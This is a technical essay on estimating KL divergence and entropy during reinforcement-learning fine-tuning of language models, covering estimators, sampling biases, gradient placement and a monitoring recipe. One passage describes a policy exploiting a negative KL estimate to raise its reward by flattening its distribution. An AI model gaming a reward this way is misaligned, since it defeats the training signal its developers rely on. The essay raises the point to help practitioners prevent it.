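The true KL is 0.368 nats. k2 underestimates it by 23 per cent, and k3 is no less noisy than k1. k3's reputation for low noise comes from cases with less drift. The next table compares three policies against the same reference model. Its last two columns give the number of independently sampled tokens needed for a standard error equal to 10 per cent of the true KL.

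| Policy | True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 | Tokens needed with k1 | Tokens needed with k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 40,000 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 320 | 340 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.685 | 0.22 | 15.6 | 10 | 52,000 |

k3 is far better than k1 near the reference model, but far worse once the policy has almost stopped sampling a token that is still likely under the reference model. In the last row, the policy samples B once in a thousand tokens, and each B has a k3 value of 493. A sample of 1,000 tokens contains no B 37 per cent of the time. k3 is then 0.193 nats for every token, so the estimate is less than a third of the true value, and the lack of spread gives no sign of the error. On the same sample, k1 gives 0.692, an error of 1 per cent.

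Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a true KL of 0.5, these ratios were 2 and 1.7, and k2 had a bias of 25 per cent. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2. This fits the test results, but the tests didn't go beyond 0.5 nats.

The noise in k3 also depends on whether r is the ratio for a single token or for a whole response. Suppose the policy (0.9, 0.1) writes ten tokens, so the true KL is 3.68 nats per response. Summing either k1 or k3 over the ten tokens gives a standard deviation of about 2.1. If r is instead the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the ten token ratios, the standard deviation of k3 is about 165.

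Amini and colleagues tested the whole-response form on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, although missing a few rare responses would also lower it. The extreme k3 values came from negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model rarely wrote but to which the original model assigned high probability.

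### Summing over the whole vocabulary

At each position, the models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but k1, k2 and k3 use only one of these. Amini and colleagues use them all. Their estimator samples a response as usual and then adds up the exact KL at each of its positions:

Σ_t Σ_v π(v|h_t) log [ π(v|h_t) / π_ref(v|h_t) ]

Here v runs over the vocabulary and h_t is the text before position t. The average of this sum over sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of the KL per response. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given something already known, here the preceding text. This replacement never increases the variance. The estimate also can't be negative, since the term at each position is itself a KL divergence.

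In the two-token example, the models differ by 0.368 nats at every position, so one response of two tokens gives exactly 0.736. Real models differ more after some texts than others, so the estimate still varies between responses. On GPT-2, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 with k1 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give.

Summing over the whole vocabulary adds little arithmetic compared with running the models, which have to produce the full distribution anyway. Memory is the harder constraint. For one response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each model's probabilities take up 600 MB at four bytes each. A monitoring job with both models loaded can process a few positions at a time, add their contribution to the total, and discard the probabilities. If the job loads the models one after the other, it would have to save the first model's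 probabilities, which take up 300 GB for 500 such responses.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compute the sum exactly for the policy's k most probable tokens, then sample one token from the rest of the vocabulary and multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of those remaining tokens. The result is unbiased for any k. With k = 32, a job could save the selected tokens and their log-probabilities in roughly 130 MB and look up the same tokens' log-probabilities when it runs the reference model.

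Leaving out the remainder can make the KL estimate inaccurate. In the two-token example, keeping only token A gives 0.529 nats instead of 0.368. Leaving out the remainder barely changed the average score in Zhang and Ba's training experiments, from 42.3 to 42.2 per cent, but that score measures task performance, not the accuracy of the estimate.

### What makes an estimate wrong

As the previous section showed, the average log-ratio is misleading when another model generated the tokens, and so is k3. Suppose the current policy is (0.9, 0.1), but the tokens come from an older version with probabilities (0.8, 0.2). Then k1 averages 0.148 nats and k3 averages 0.593, while the true value is still 0.368. Taking more samples doesn't help, because both averages converge to wrong values. Sampler mismatch causes the same kind of error, though usually a smaller one.

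k1 and k3 have the same expected value on correctly sampled text, so a clear difference between them is a warning that either the tokens came from another distribution or k3 is missing rare tokens. It is better to compare k1 with the full-vocabulary sum, which doesn't depend on which token the sampler chose at a position. In this example, the sum gives the correct 0.368. It still depends on the preceding text, so it only partly solves the problem of old rollouts.

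One can also reweight the samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes multiplying k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older policy's. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.9/0.8 and B a weight of 0.1/0.2, and the average returns to 0.368. This corrects for the difference between the policies in choosing each token, but not in generating the text before it. Correcting for both requires a weight for the whole response, and Shah and colleagues warn that such weights have high variance for long responses. For monitoring, sampling new text is simpler.

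#### Altered sampling

Temperature changes the distribution of samples in a similar way. If the sampler runs the policy (0.9, 0.1) at a temperature of 1.2, k1 averages 0.28 nats and k3 averages 0.45.

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches p. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler always takes the most probable token. Every sample is then A, so the average log-ratio is log(0.6/0.9), or −0.405 nats, while the true KL is 0.311 nats.

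A negative estimate can harm training if it is part of the reward. Subtracting β times a negative number raises the reward, so the policy can gain reward by flattening its distribution. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for the TRL training library warns that exploiting this error may be much easier than learning the task. It gives the same warning about setting a minimum response length, which makes the sampler ignore the end-of-response token until the response reaches that length. It recommends turning off top-k sampling, top-p sampling and the minimum length.

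*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps top-p sampling but records which tokens were available at each position and applies the same restriction to the policy during training. This makes the old and new policies comparable, but the KL then measures how far the restricted policy, rather than the full policy, is from the reference model. In the example, restricting the policy to A gives a KL of log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. Restricting the reference model as well would give zero.

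#### Masks and clipping

Training code uses a mask to mark which tokens to include. An agent's transcript contains search results and other text that the policy did not write, and the log-ratios of those tokens don't measure the policy's KL. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) rightly excludes this text from the KL term.

A mask can also hide real drift. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) masks the final answer out of both the learning signal and the KL term, leaving only the reasoning. If the dashboard reuses this mask, the logged KL omits any change in how the model writes its answers. A monitoring job therefore needs its own mask that keeps every token the policy generated, including the end-of-response token.

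Some libraries also cap extreme values. The source code of verl, a widely used open-source RL library, limits each k3 value to 10, a cap that takes effect when the reference model gives a sampled token more than about 14 times the probability that the policy does. For the policy (0.999, 0.001), the cap lowers the k3 value for B from 493 to 10 and the average k3 from 0.685 to 0.20 nats. This keeps training numerically stable but makes the estimate too low when the drift is large. The code does not cap k1. It also lists a full-vocabulary option, but selecting it produces an error.

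### Averages per token and per response

Because the KL per response grows with length, it can rise while the KL per token falls. Suppose a policy writes 1,000-token responses with a KL of 0.01 nats per token, and later writes 4,000-token responses with a KL of 0.005 nats per token. The KL per response has doubled from 10 nats to 20, although the KL per token has halved.

There are also two ways to average per token. For example, one response might have 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10 nats, and another might have 1,900 tokens and a total of 19 nats.

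| Method | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| Average of the response totals | 14.5 per response |
| All log-ratios divided by all tokens | 0.0145 per token |
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.055 per token |

The last method weights all responses equally, so a token in a short response counts for more than a token in a long one. The original GRPO objective averages this way. verl uses the pooled average by default in most of its loss functions and offers response sums as an alternative.

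Documentation doesn't always specify how a logged KL value was averaged. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes its logged KL only as the "mean" divergence between the two policies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss differently by default. The guide advises recording the estimator, where it enters the objective, and the averaging method for every run.

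KL per response is the better main figure for comparing checkpoints, because the penalised objective uses it. Average response length should appear beside it, so that readers can tell whether KL rose because responses got longer or because the two models' predictions differ more at each token.

### Measuring KL and penalising it

Using the KL as a penalty requires an estimate of its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Differentiating an accurate estimate of the KL does not necessarily give an accurate estimate of its gradient.

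Changing the parameters has two effects on an average over samples. It changes the value assigned to each sample, and it changes how often the policy produces that sample. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Training code usually includes only one of the two gradient terms. If k is part of the loss, automatic differentiation gives the first term, because it treats the samples as fixed. If the code subtracts k from the reward, the RL update gives the second.

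The two-token example covers a single position. For the policy (0.9, 0.1), a positive gradient with respect to the log-odds of A pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The last column summarises Shah and colleagues' main experiments.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
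| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 (correct) | Not tested |

With k1 in the loss, the gradients from A and B cancel exactly. The logged penalty is an unbiased estimate of the KL, but on average it doesn't restrain the policy and only adds noise to the gradient. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. k2 in the loss gives a biased estimate of the KL but a correct gradient.

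k3 in the loss, the version used in GRPO, follows the gradient of the reference-to-policy KL at each position. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive this result and call that direction "reverse" KL, the opposite of the usual convention. The penalty does pull the policy back towards the reference model, but it leads to a different optimum. If A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0 and β is 0.1, the penalised objective from the first section gives A a probability of 0.99995. With k3 in the loss, the optimum is 0.952.

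In that case k3 restrains the policy more, because its gradient strongly opposes abandoning a token that the reference model makes likely, though it opposes new behaviour much more weakly. Suppose the reference model uses some trick once in 100,000 responses and the policy now uses it in one in ten, and treat the choice to use it as a single token. The KL is 0.83 nats, which k3 estimates correctly on average. The correct gradient is 0.838, but using k3 in the loss gives 0.100, about an eighth as much. A logged penalty can therefore be accurate even when it barely restrains the policy.

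#### Evidence from training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens each. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6.2 per cent on mathematics and 19.1 per cent on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gain was 15.9 per cent on mathematics and 3.7 per cent on science.

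In a further test on Qwen, Shah and colleagues put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Using k3 in both places also gave better results than using it in the loss alone. This supports the idea that the gradient matters, rather than some other advantage of k1. But the strength of the penalty at a given β depends on where the estimator is placed, and lower values of β generally gave better results, so part of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty. They also measured entropy and the reference-to-policy KL, and neither explained the difference.

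The choice of estimator and where it is placed also mattered in asynchronous training, where rollouts come from older policies and none of the four combinations gives an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of delay. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty.

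Tang and Munos found that the choice matters less when drift is small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves of reward against KL, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal close to the reference model. With k1 in the loss, the model reached the same reward only at a higher KL.

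They then tested a case with large drift by training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the KL as the only objective. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while using k3 in the loss did little to reduce it.

Using k3 in the loss also makes the gradient noisy when drift is large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that when the policy gives a sampled token much less probability than the reference model does, the gradient gives that token a very large, unbounded weight. These noisy updates accumulate and can make training unstable.

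#### Token penalties and response penalties

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty should account for a token's effect on later text. An early token can lead the policy into contexts where its predictions differ more from the reference model's. Penalties in the loss usually ignore this effect, so Tang and Munos say such penalties give at best part of the KL gradient for a whole response. In their imitation experiment, including the effect reduced the KL faster.

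Zhang and Ba argue against using a response-level penalty to train reasoning models, because it penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it, possibly over thousands of tokens. They compared several methods for training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which uses a response-level penalty, averaged 10.6 per cent across seven datasets, against 31.2 per cent for GRPO. A token-level penalty with a slowly updated reference model reached 34.8 per cent. The experiment compared whole methods, so the penalty may not account for all of the gap. The success of k1 in the reward in Shah and colleagues' experiments is evidence against their argument, at least for responses of about 1,000 tokens.

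The software can compute the logged KL value separately from whichever penalty a run uses. verl's "k3+" setting reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same combination. verl's configuration files use "kl" for k1, "mse" for k2 and "low_var_kl" for k3.

### A logging recipe

A monitoring job should sample from the unmodified policy and score the samples with both models in the same program. The full-vocabulary sum is the best main estimate, and k1 is a check on the sampling. The two should have the same average, so a gap between them much larger than its error bar means the tokens did not come from the policy being scored.

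The error bar on a KL estimate should be computed from the variation between prompts, not between tokens. Tokens in the same response share a context, and their log-ratios are often correlated. Treating 1,000 such tokens as independent could make the error bar too small by a factor of up to about 32.

```text
for each prompt x in the fixed set:
    for j = 1 to m:
        y = sample(policy, x, temperature=1,
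                   top_k=off, top_p=1, min_length=off)
        P = policy log-probabilities at every position of y
        Q = reference log-probabilities at the same positions

        full[j]   = sum over t, v of exp(P[t,v]) * (P[t,v] - Q[t,v])
        k1[j]     = sum over t of (P[t,y_t] - Q[t,y_t])
        length[j] = number of tokens in y, with the end token

    F[x] = mean(full)
    G[x] = mean(full - k1)
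    L[x] = mean(length)

n = number of prompts
log "KL per response":  mean(F) ± 1.96 * sd(F) / sqrt(n)
log "sampling check":   mean(G) ± 1.96 * sd(G) / sqrt(n)
log "KL per token":     sum(F) / sum(L)
log "mean length":      mean(L)
save F, the checkpoint, reference, prompt set and settings
```

One response per prompt (m = 1) is enough to start with. If the error bar is too wide, adding prompts usually helps more than adding responses per prompt. To compare two checkpoints, one can subtract their saved F values prompt by prompt and compute the error bar from the differences. Some prompts produce far more drift than others at every checkpoint, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

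## Measuring and reading entropy

A monitoring job can calculate entropy from the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model. Logging entropy therefore takes little compute, and a dashboard can show it even for runs that never compute KL. But a policy can drift far from the reference model while its entropy stays constant, as the first section showed, so an entropy curve can't replace a KL curve.

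### Three quantities called entropy

Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position:

H_t = −Σ_v π(v|h_t) log π(v|h_t)

The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of choices. It is 1 when the policy is certain, 2 when the policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 1.38 for the distribution (0.9, 0.1).

Mean token entropy averages H_t over the sampled tokens, and it is the figure most dashboards log. Response entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. As with KL, it equals an expected sum over positions:

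H(π) = E [ Σ_t H_t ]

If a policy writes a two-token response and at each position chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the mean token entropy is 0.325 nats and the response entropy is 0.650 nats. Like the two KL figures, these two entropies can move in opposite directions when response length changes. If a policy goes from 1,000-token responses at 0.3 nats per token to 4,000-token responses at 0.1, mean token entropy falls but response entropy rises from 300 nats to 400.

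Papers use the names loosely. For example, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) defines the "total entropy" of a response as an average over its tokens.

The averaging rule matters, as it does for KL. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, average within each response first. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, pool the tokens of all responses to a prompt. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer.) Take a 100-token response at 0.5 nats per token and a 900-token response at 0.1:

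| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | 0.30 nats per token |
| Total entropy divided by total tokens | 0.14 nats per token |
| Average of the response totals | 70 nats per response |

The pooled average also changes with response length. If the second response grows to 1,800 tokens at the same 0.1 nats per token, the pooled average falls to 0.12, although entropy has not fallen at any position. The first method still gives 0.30.

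### Entropy, reference surprisal and KL

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of policy-to-reference KL gives two terms:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π log π − Σ π log π_ref

The first term is minus the entropy of the policy. The second, with its minus sign, is the reference surprisal, which is the average negative log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's samples. So

KL(π‖π_ref) = reference surprisal − entropy

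At the start of RL the two models are the same, so surprisal equals entropy and the KL is zero. After that, KL rises whenever surprisal rises by more than entropy does, or falls by less. The table shows three ways of moving away from a reference model with probabilities (0.9, 0.1).

| Policy | Reference surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), no change | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
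| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2.083 | 0.325 | 1.758 |

In the second row, entropy falls almost to zero but the policy has drifted little, because it has only put more probability on outputs that were already the most likely under the reference model. The last row is the reversal from the first section, with the most drift and no change in entropy. If entropy on a fixed set of prompts changes by more than sampling error, the policy has changed, but we can't infer anything about drift from unchanged entropy.

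The identity also holds for whole responses. The monitoring job in the previous section already has the log-probabilities P and Q of the policy and the reference model, so it needs two more lines:

```text
ent[j] = -sum over t, v of exp(P[t,v]) * P[t,v]
sur[j] = -sum over t, v of exp(P[t,v]) * Q[t,v]
```

For every response, `sur[j] - ent[j]` must equal the full-vocabulary KL, `full[j]`. Logging the two parts separately shows whether KL rose because the policy became more certain or because it moved towards text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

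### How entropy collapses

Entropy collapse occurs when entropy falls so low during training that samples become nearly identical. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, recorded a clear case while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. Mean token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The results were similar with one update per batch of rollouts and with eight.

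A response's advantage is its reward relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. Hao and colleagues show that an update's effect on entropy depends on the sign of the advantage and on the token's probability before the update. The threshold between likely and unlikely tokens is exp(−H_t), where H_t is the entropy of the distribution the token is drawn from. For the distribution (0.9, 0.1), the threshold is 0.72.

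| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

These effects would roughly cancel if correct and incorrect responses were equally likely under the policy. But a competent model's likely responses tend to be correct, so training mostly rewards responses that were already likely, and entropy falls.

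The next batch of rollouts comes from this narrower policy, so it contains even more of the likely responses. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the narrowing therefore compounds.

Eventually the responses to a prompt become so alike that they all receive the same reward. Their advantages are then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong, and the software samples eight responses per prompt. The last column gives the gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of A.

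| Probability of A | Entropy (nats) | Groups of eight with no reward difference | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 43% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 92% | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 99.2% | 0.001 |

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) states that without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of the gradient.

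In this example the missing gradient does no harm, because the policy has already learned the right answer. It does harm when the correct answer is very unlikely. If that answer has a probability of 0.001, 99.2 per cent of groups contain only wrong answers, and the policy almost never gets a chance to learn. Collapse can cause this because the same weights serve all prompts. When training rewards a method that solves most questions, the policy may come to use it everywhere, including on questions that need a different method.

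### Entropy explosion

The opposite failure is an entropy explosion, in which the policy keeps becoming less certain. A common remedy for collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy times a coefficient to the objective. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, but with 0.002, entropy rose continuously in the later stages of training.

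The bonus favours uncertainty at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. The reward gradient can oppose the bonus when responses to a prompt earn different rewards, but if they all earn the same reward, only the bonus updates the policy. Xu and colleagues warn that the entropy term can dominate the advantage signal, making updates unstable and performance worse.

Long responses are especially sensitive to extra randomness. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a 1,000-token response avoids such mistakes 37 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to 1 per cent reduces that to 0.004 per cent. Almost every response then fails, so the rewards are again all equal and do not counteract the entropy bonus.

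Entropy can both collapse and explode in a single run. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it may swing between the two under entropy bonuses. The symptom index in Verma's guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026), includes entropy that collapses and then explodes, and advises checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length first.

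### Does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues found a strikingly regular relation between the two. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, by default without a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in validation score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Plotting score R against mean token entropy H, they could fit each run with

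R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.8. The formula then gives a score of 0.305 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 0.468 at 0.1, and 0.5 at zero. By the time entropy has fallen to 0.1, most of the possible gain is gone, and the run can never exceed b − a, or 0.5. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward.

When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the formula also predicted the scores of the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three RL algorithms gave the same curve for a 7-billion-parameter model.

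So entropy can forecast the rest of an ordinary run, but this is weaker evidence that losing entropy causes the score to rise. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and two curves of that shape will trace a smooth line when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other.

Cui and colleagues' own remedies also break the pattern. One, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens whose updates reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page on reproducing the experiments, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one. Under the original curve, higher entropy would have meant lower scores. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to runs without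 such interventions, and say the relation may not be universal, since researchers using other models or off-policy data have found different patterns.

#### A study that varied entropy

The best test is to change entropy deliberately and measure the effect on performance. Jin and colleagues did this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many variants of GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and 16 responses per prompt. They tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming) and IF-Eval (following instructions), sampling 64 responses to each question. Avg@64 is the average accuracy of those responses, and Pass@64 is the share of questions with at least one correct response.

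The next table gives the rank correlations between entropy and each score. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises. The last two columns come from a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Qwen, Avg@64 | Qwen, Pass@64 | Llama, Avg@64 | Llama, Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
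| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

For Qwen, lower entropy went with much better programming and worse instruction following, while average accuracy in mathematics showed little relation to entropy. The correlation between entropy and IF-Eval score was 0.63 for Qwen but −0.83 for Llama. The Llama figures deserve less weight because they probably come from only six models, since most of them are values that a comparison of exactly six would produce. With so few models, a correlation as strong as −0.83 would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. But if even the sign of the correlation depends on the benchmark and the model, nobody can judge a model's quality from its entropy curve.

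In the most informative run, Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding an entropy bonus. The bonus grew stronger whenever entropy was below its level before training, 0.3657 nats, and weaker when it was above. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended above that of the run without the bonus. A model can therefore improve at mathematics without a lasting loss of entropy.

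The benefit of preventing collapse was small, though. The untrained model averaged 20.4 per cent on the five mathematics benchmarks. These are some of the trained versions:

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, Avg@64 (%) | LiveCodeBench, Avg@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 7.9 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 |
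| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 10.9 |
| Only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 3.6 |

The run that maintained its entropy scored only 0.4 points higher in mathematics than the run whose entropy collapsed, and about half as much in programming. Across all 19 versions, final entropy varied by a factor of 60, but the mathematics average stayed between 42.2 and 45.7 per cent. The scores come from the best checkpoint and the entropies from the last step, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, these runs don't fit well with the idea that entropy sets a ceiling on performance.

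Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, reached a similar result with six training objectives and two sizes of Qwen2.5. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model's MATH500 score still rose from 36 to 71 per cent. No ranking of the objectives by entropy matched their ranking by accuracy. They used only one random seed per setting, so small differences between objectives mean little. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* goes further and uses low entropy itself as the reward, which is relevant to the later discussion of gains from random rewards.

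Cui and colleagues' fit is compatible with these results. Entropy and score can predict each other within a single unmodified run because both follow the progress of training, but that link disappears between runs with different settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting findings and treats it as an open question whether entropy affects performance directly.

### What moves entropy up and down

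Two runs in the table above test the account of collapse given earlier. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy collapsed further than in any other run. When they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, entropy more than doubled. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. Reducing the weight of those tokens whenever entropy fell below 0.2 nats kept entropy near that level and gave the best mathematics average of all the versions, 45.7 per cent.

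Clipping has a large effect on entropy because its upper limit mostly holds back unlikely tokens in good responses, which are the ones that would raise entropy. GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the rollout. If the token has a positive advantage and this ratio passes the upper limit, usually 1.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because that would take a probability of 1.08. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28, and when Jin and colleagues did the same, entropy rose during training.

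The lower limit keeps unlikely tokens in bad responses from losing too much probability in one batch. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse slightly worse, with a final entropy of 0.016 nats, and raising it to 0.88 left entropy at 0.047 nats.

Under the usual limits, entropy fell further with more updates per batch, ending at 0.118 nats with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, extra updates made entropy rise faster. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 more varied ones also lowered final entropy, from 0.118 nats to 0.024, though the average mathematics score was a point higher.

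Researchers have also tried to predict entropy changes from a formula. Cui and colleagues derive that, for a small update,

change in H_t ≈ −Cov( log π(v|h_t), Δz(v) )

where z(v) is the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the policy. For the distribution (0.9, 0.1), raising the logit of A by 0.1 gives a predicted fall of 0.0198 nats, and the true fall is 0.0194.

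Reports differ on how well this works in practice. Yu, Li and Wu found that it gave the right direction for 42 of 44 changes between successive checkpoints. Hao and colleagues found almost no relation for individual tokens, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. Jin and colleagues also found weak correlations. The results probably differ because Yu, Li and Wu used the change in logits between checkpoints, while the others predicted that change from the advantages. Jin and colleagues point out that this prediction assumes a simpler optimiser than the one people use to train language models.

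### What an entropy reading means

Entropy tracks sample diversity well. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences across responses averaged 0.88 for Qwen and was 0.89 for Llama. Low entropy is therefore a good warning that repeated sampling will produce near-copies and that RL has few alternatives left to explore. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions and attempts at self-correction tend to appear where entropy is high.

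A model can vary its wording without varying its reasoning. Yu, Li and Wu sorted valid correct solutions by their mathematical strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, again as the exponential of an entropy. Every trained model they could assess had lost some, keeping between 84 and 99.9 per cent of the original number. Models that kept more also tended to solve more MATH500 problems within 64 attempts, but that comparison covers only five or six training methods at each model size, so the link is tentative. GTPO, with its near-zero entropy, kept the fewest strategies at both sizes and also solved the fewest problems in 64 attempts, even though its accuracy on a single attempt was respectable, which suggests that an average accuracy score can hide this kind of loss.

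A fall in entropy can also be entirely good. Suppose the reference model gives four responses a probability of 0.25 each, and two of them are correct. One policy keeps only the two correct responses, with equal probability, so it is always right. Another keeps one correct and one wrong response, also with equal probability, so it is right half the time. Both policies have an entropy of 0.693 nats, down from 1.386, and a KL of 0.693 nats from the reference model.

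Entropy can fall without any change in how the model writes correct or incorrect responses. Suppose failed responses average 0.4 nats per token and successful ones 0.2. If the success rate rises from 25 to 75 per cent, mean token entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.25 nats because there are fewer failures. Yu, Li and Wu found that failed responses had higher entropy in all 12 trained models they compared, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them when they compared successes and failures on the same questions. It therefore helps to log entropy separately for correct and incorrect responses.

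Very low entropy also makes the model's probabilities less useful as a sign of confidence. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave correct responses higher average log-probabilities per token than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both had risen and the gap had narrowed. Deliberately lowering entropy made this worse, and an entropy bonus made it milder. They call this miscalibration, but they measured how well probability separates right answers from wrong ones and did not test whether a stated confidence of 80 per cent means being right 80 per cent of the time.

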